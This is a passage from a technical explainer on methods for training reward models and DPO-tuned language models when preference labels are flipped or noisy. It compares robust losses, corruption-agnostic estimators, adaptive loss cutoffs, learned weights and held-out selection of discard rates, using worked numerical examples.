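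The method can work very well when it is given the right noise rate. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels on film reviews. Robust DPO still reached an average reward of 0.99, the same as DPO on clean data, while ordinary DPO reached 0.88 with the flipped labels. But the researchers knew the rate because they had flipped the labels themselves.

### Losses that tolerate a high guess

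Wang and colleagues designed their losses, URM for reward models and UDPO for language models, so that guessing too high would be safe. For a reward gap g in favour of the recorded winner, both use

−log[(e^g + a)/(e^g + 1)], where a = c/(1 − c).

Apart from a constant, this is the negative log of (1 − c)σ(g) + cσ(−g), the probability of the recorded label if labels flip at rate c. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues had considered and rejected this loss because its average over the flips differs from the clean loss. But with unlimited data and a flexible model, it leads to the same gaps as robust DPO, so the table above applies to both.

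URM and UDPO have the advantage of a floor. When c is too high and the gap grows without limit, the pull on the model fades instead of staying at 0.25. A label that strongly contradicts the model also has little pull, as in Hölder-DPO.

Wang and colleagues prove that assuming any noise rate at or above the true one leads to the right solution. Their proof relies on every clean label being certain, in which case an infinite gap is correct. On close calls, assuming too high a rate distorts the learned preferences. In the table, assuming 30% turns a true gap of 1 into 1.71, which implies that 85% of careful judges would agree when only 73% do.

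They didn't estimate the noise rate in their experiments. They tried a = 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, which correspond to assumed noise rates of 29%, 37.5% and 44%, and used the best setting for each noise level. They don't describe a separate validation set for this choice. They recommend that practitioners use a = 0.8 with a loss rescaled to keep the updates from becoming too small.

The high guesses did no obvious harm. On the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF with no added flips, Llama-3.2-3B trained with UDPO beat its starting model in 90.8% of comparisons judged by GPT-5, against 88.0% with robust DPO and 85.4% with DPO. Yet all three assumed rates were above the rough 28% ceiling for HH-RLHF as a whole. With 40% added flips, the win rates were 85.6% for UDPO, 84.4% for robust DPO and 69.8% for DPO. These results show that the models wrote better answers, but not whether they learned how strong the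 preferences were.

Wang and colleagues also tried flipping labels more often on pairs with similar scores. At an average flip rate of 40%, UDPO won 68.0% of comparisons with a smaller model, against 56.4% for DPO. This instance-dependent noise is mild because the clear pairs keep most of their labels. A bias that reverses clear pairs would be much harder to correct.

Other robust losses replace the noise rate with another parameter, which still has to suit the data. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) tests variants of DPO that optimize for a worst-case shift in the preferences, where a parameter sets the size of the shift. According to an AI judge, all the variants beat ordinary DPO under heavy noise, but they tended to do worse under light noise.

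### Estimators that don't need the corruption level

Statisticians have a general way to avoid guessing the corruption level, though it covers a narrower class of problems. Many robust estimators require an upper bound b on the corrupted share of the data. If the true share t is no larger than b, the estimate lies within a known distance f(b) of the truth. If t is larger, the estimate could be arbitrarily far from it. Setting b high is therefore safe but makes the estimate less precise.

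Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar (2022), in *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level*, run the estimator with many bounds and compare the results. Suppose a developer is estimating an average and gets these invented figures:

| Assumed bound b | Guaranteed error f(b) | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 20% | 2.0 | 6.5 |
| 10% | 1.0 | 7.2 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 9.5 |

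If at most 5% of the data were corrupted, the last two guarantees would both hold, and their estimates could differ by at most 1.5. They differ by 2.3, so more than 5% must be corrupted. The estimate for 10% is consistent with the estimates for both larger bounds. Under the rule, the developer chooses the smallest bound whose estimate is consistent with those for all larger bounds, and so reports 7.2, the estimate for 10%.

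This is safe even if the true share is 20%. The estimate of 7.2 is within 1 + 2 = 3 of the estimate for 20%, which is itself within 2 of the truth, so the total error is at most 5. In general, the error is at most 3f(t), three times the guarantee for a developer who knew the true share t. A variant that looks for a point within range of all the relevant estimates reduces the factor to two, and Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar prove that no method can do better. The developer needs only a moderate number of runs, because bounds spaced a factor of 1.1 apart are close enough together.

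The chosen bound isn't an estimate of the corruption level. If the corrupted values barely affect the average, the estimates could agree down to a very small b.

The method also requires a numerical guarantee f(b) that increases with b. The true corrupted share must be below the level at which the estimator breaks down, and that level is always less than one half. Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar prove the result for estimating distributions and their parameters, and leave regression and gradient descent open. Nobody has such a guarantee for a large reward model trained on preference pairs. Robust DPO's error bound holds only when it is given the exact noise rate, so running it with several rates wouldn't produce the nested guarantees that the method requires.

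The function f must also not depend on another unknown quantity. Suppose nine tenths of the values are 0 and one tenth lie far away. The distant values may be corruptions of a distribution that always gives 0, or they may be genuine. Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar show that no method can get a comparable guarantee when both the natural spread and the amount of corruption are unknown. Preference data have the same problem, because a minority label may have been flipped or may reflect real disagreement over a close call.

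### Cuts that adapt during training

Selection-based training can set its cutoff from the behaviour of the models instead of a noise rate. Schäfer, Kälber and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture-agnostic Lipschitz-constant Bayesian header*, adapt Co-teaching, which normally needs the noise rate. In each batch of images, they discard a share equal to

0.1 + 0.2 × (share of images on which the two networks disagree),

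up to a maximum of 0.5. Since the networks can't disagree on more than all the images, the formula never exceeds 0.3 and the stated maximum has no effect. The rule always discards between 10% and 30%, so it contains a guess about the noise rate after all.

The results fit that guess. When Schäfer and colleagues swapped the labels of 15% of the images with those of similar-looking ones, the method averaged 92.3% accuracy, compared with 90.5% for ordinary training. With no added errors, the method averaged 97.3% and ordinary training 98.5%, probably because the method still discarded at least a tenth of every batch. Both differences are small compared with the variation between runs and datasets.

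Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, use training losses to set the cutoff for preferences between clips of robot movement. Suppose no clean label has a loss above ρ. The model then gives every clean label a probability of at least e^(−ρ), so a flipped label gets at most 1 − e^(−ρ), and its loss is at least about −ln ρ + ρ/2. With ρ = 0.1, every flipped label has a loss of at least 2.35, far above the clean ones. RIME keeps the pairs with a loss below

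−ln ρ + ρ/2 + ks,

where ρ is now the highest loss among the pairs it trusted at the last update and s is the standard deviation of the losses. The multiplier k falls from 3 to 1 during training, which makes the filter stricter. RIME also reverses a label if the model gives it a probability below one in a thousand.

In simulations with 30% of labels flipped, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues compared RIME with a rule that discarded up to 30% of the pairs, matching the true noise rate. RIME succeeded in 58.5% of attempts at a hammering task, compared with 37.6% for the rule, and in 80.0% of attempts at pressing a button, compared with 74.1%. The two performed about equally well on a four-legged walking task. Results varied widely between the five runs, and RIME also pre-trains its reward model, so its cutoff isn't the only difference between the methods. But removing only the cutoff lowered RIME's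 success at pressing the button from 80.0% to 35.1%.

RIME used the same constants in its cutoff at all the error rates tested, so it didn't need the rate as an input, but the researchers acknowledge that its extra settings may need tuning. The reasoning behind the cutoff also fails when careful judges disagree. If 70% of them prefer one clip, a perfect model gives the clean labels from the other 30% a loss of 1.2. Flipped labels can have losses as low as 0.36, so no cutoff separates clean labels from flipped ones.

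### Learned weights

A developer can also give every pair a weight instead of deciding which ones to discard. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, work out what the weights have to achieve. If labels for the first response have weight w₁ and labels for the second have weight w₂, weighted DPO learns a gap of

log[q/(1 − q)] + log(w₁/w₂).

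In the earlier example, a pair with a true gap of 1 and 10% noise received 685 labels for the stronger response and 315 for the weaker one. Giving the labels for the stronger response 1.25 times as much weight restores the gap to 1. The right weights therefore depend on the difference between p and q, which can't be determined from the noisy labels.

Qu and colleagues use a small network to choose the weights and a separate objective to evaluate them. They prove that this recovers the clean preferences if the separate objective uses the clean preference distribution and some other idealised conditions hold. Their practical method, PACMR-DPO, has no clean labels, so it translates each prompt into Chinese and back, then checks whether the model still chooses the same one of the two responses. It uses only pairs on which the model is fairly confident.

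The theorem doesn't cover this substitute. A model that always prefers the longer response will make the same choice after the prompt is translated, so the check can't detect that bias.

The weights did separate random flips, but less well as noise increased. Qu and colleagues report these averages:

| Dataset and flips | Weight of unflipped pairs | Weight of flipped pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, 20% | 0.72 | 0.33 |
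| Reddit summaries, 40% | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| HH-RLHF, 20% | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| HH-RLHF, 40% | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The weights can't be used to estimate the noise rate either. On HH-RLHF, the average weight over all pairs was 0.51 whether 20% or 40% of the labels were flipped.

On HH-RLHF with 30% flips, PACMR-DPO beat ordinary DPO in 74% of comparisons, and robust DPO did so in 50%. At 40% flips, both won about 41%. The confidence threshold partly replaces the noise rate as something to tune. On the summaries with 20% flips, thresholds of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70 gave win rates of 55%, 62% and 51%.

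### Choosing a discard rate on noisy held-out pairs

A developer who still wants to discard data can compare several discard rates directly, even without any clean labels. Before filtering, the developer sets aside a random sample of pairs, then trains one reward model for each discard rate on the rest. If a model agrees with a share A of the clean labels, its accuracy on the recorded ones under uniform noise is

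(1 − ε)A + ε(1 − A) = ε + (1 − 2ε)A.

The model matches a recorded label either when it matches the clean label and no flip occurred, or when it contradicts the clean label and a flip did occur. For any flip rate ε below one half, observed accuracy rises with clean accuracy A, so the model with the highest observed accuracy also has the highest clean accuracy, even when the models' accuracies are close.

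Suppose a model trained after discarding 10% of the pairs has 70% accuracy on clean held-out labels, and one trained after discarding 20% has 75%. With 20% noise in the held-out labels, the developer measures 62% and 65%. The second model still scores higher, but the difference shrinks from five points to three. If the two models disagree on 15% of the held-out pairs, it takes about 640 noisy pairs for the difference to exceed its 95% margin of error, compared with 230 clean ones. At 40% noise, it takes about 5,800.

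The developer mustn't filter the held-out pairs. Doing so would make models similar to the filter look more accurate even if the filter removed correct labels, a risk we saw with HH-Clean.

Systematic errors can reverse the comparison. In the earlier example, judges always choose the longer response, which is worse in 20% of pairs. A model that learns this bias scores 100% on the recorded labels and 80% on the clean ones, while a model that learns the right preferences scores 80% on the recorded labels and 100% on the clean ones. Based on the recorded labels, the developer would choose the biased model and any discard rate that produced it.

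The order of two models can also reverse when every flip probability is below one half. Suppose model A is right and model B wrong on 6% of the pairs, which are harder and have 40% of their labels flipped, while B is right and A wrong on another 3%, which have 5% flipped. On clean labels, A is three points better. On the recorded labels, A leads by only 1.2 points on the first group and B leads by 2.7 on the second, so B appears to be ahead by 1.5 points overall.

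Held-out accuracy also cannot be used to choose the assumed rate for a corrected loss, because under uniform noise every row of the earlier table orders the pairs correctly. Choosing by the ordinary loss on held-out labels would favour the shrunken gaps. At 20% noise, on pairs with a true gap of 3, a model that predicts the gap correctly has an average loss of 0.73, which is worse than the 0.69 it would have with no preference. A model that predicts the shrunken gap of 1.22 has an average loss of 0.54.
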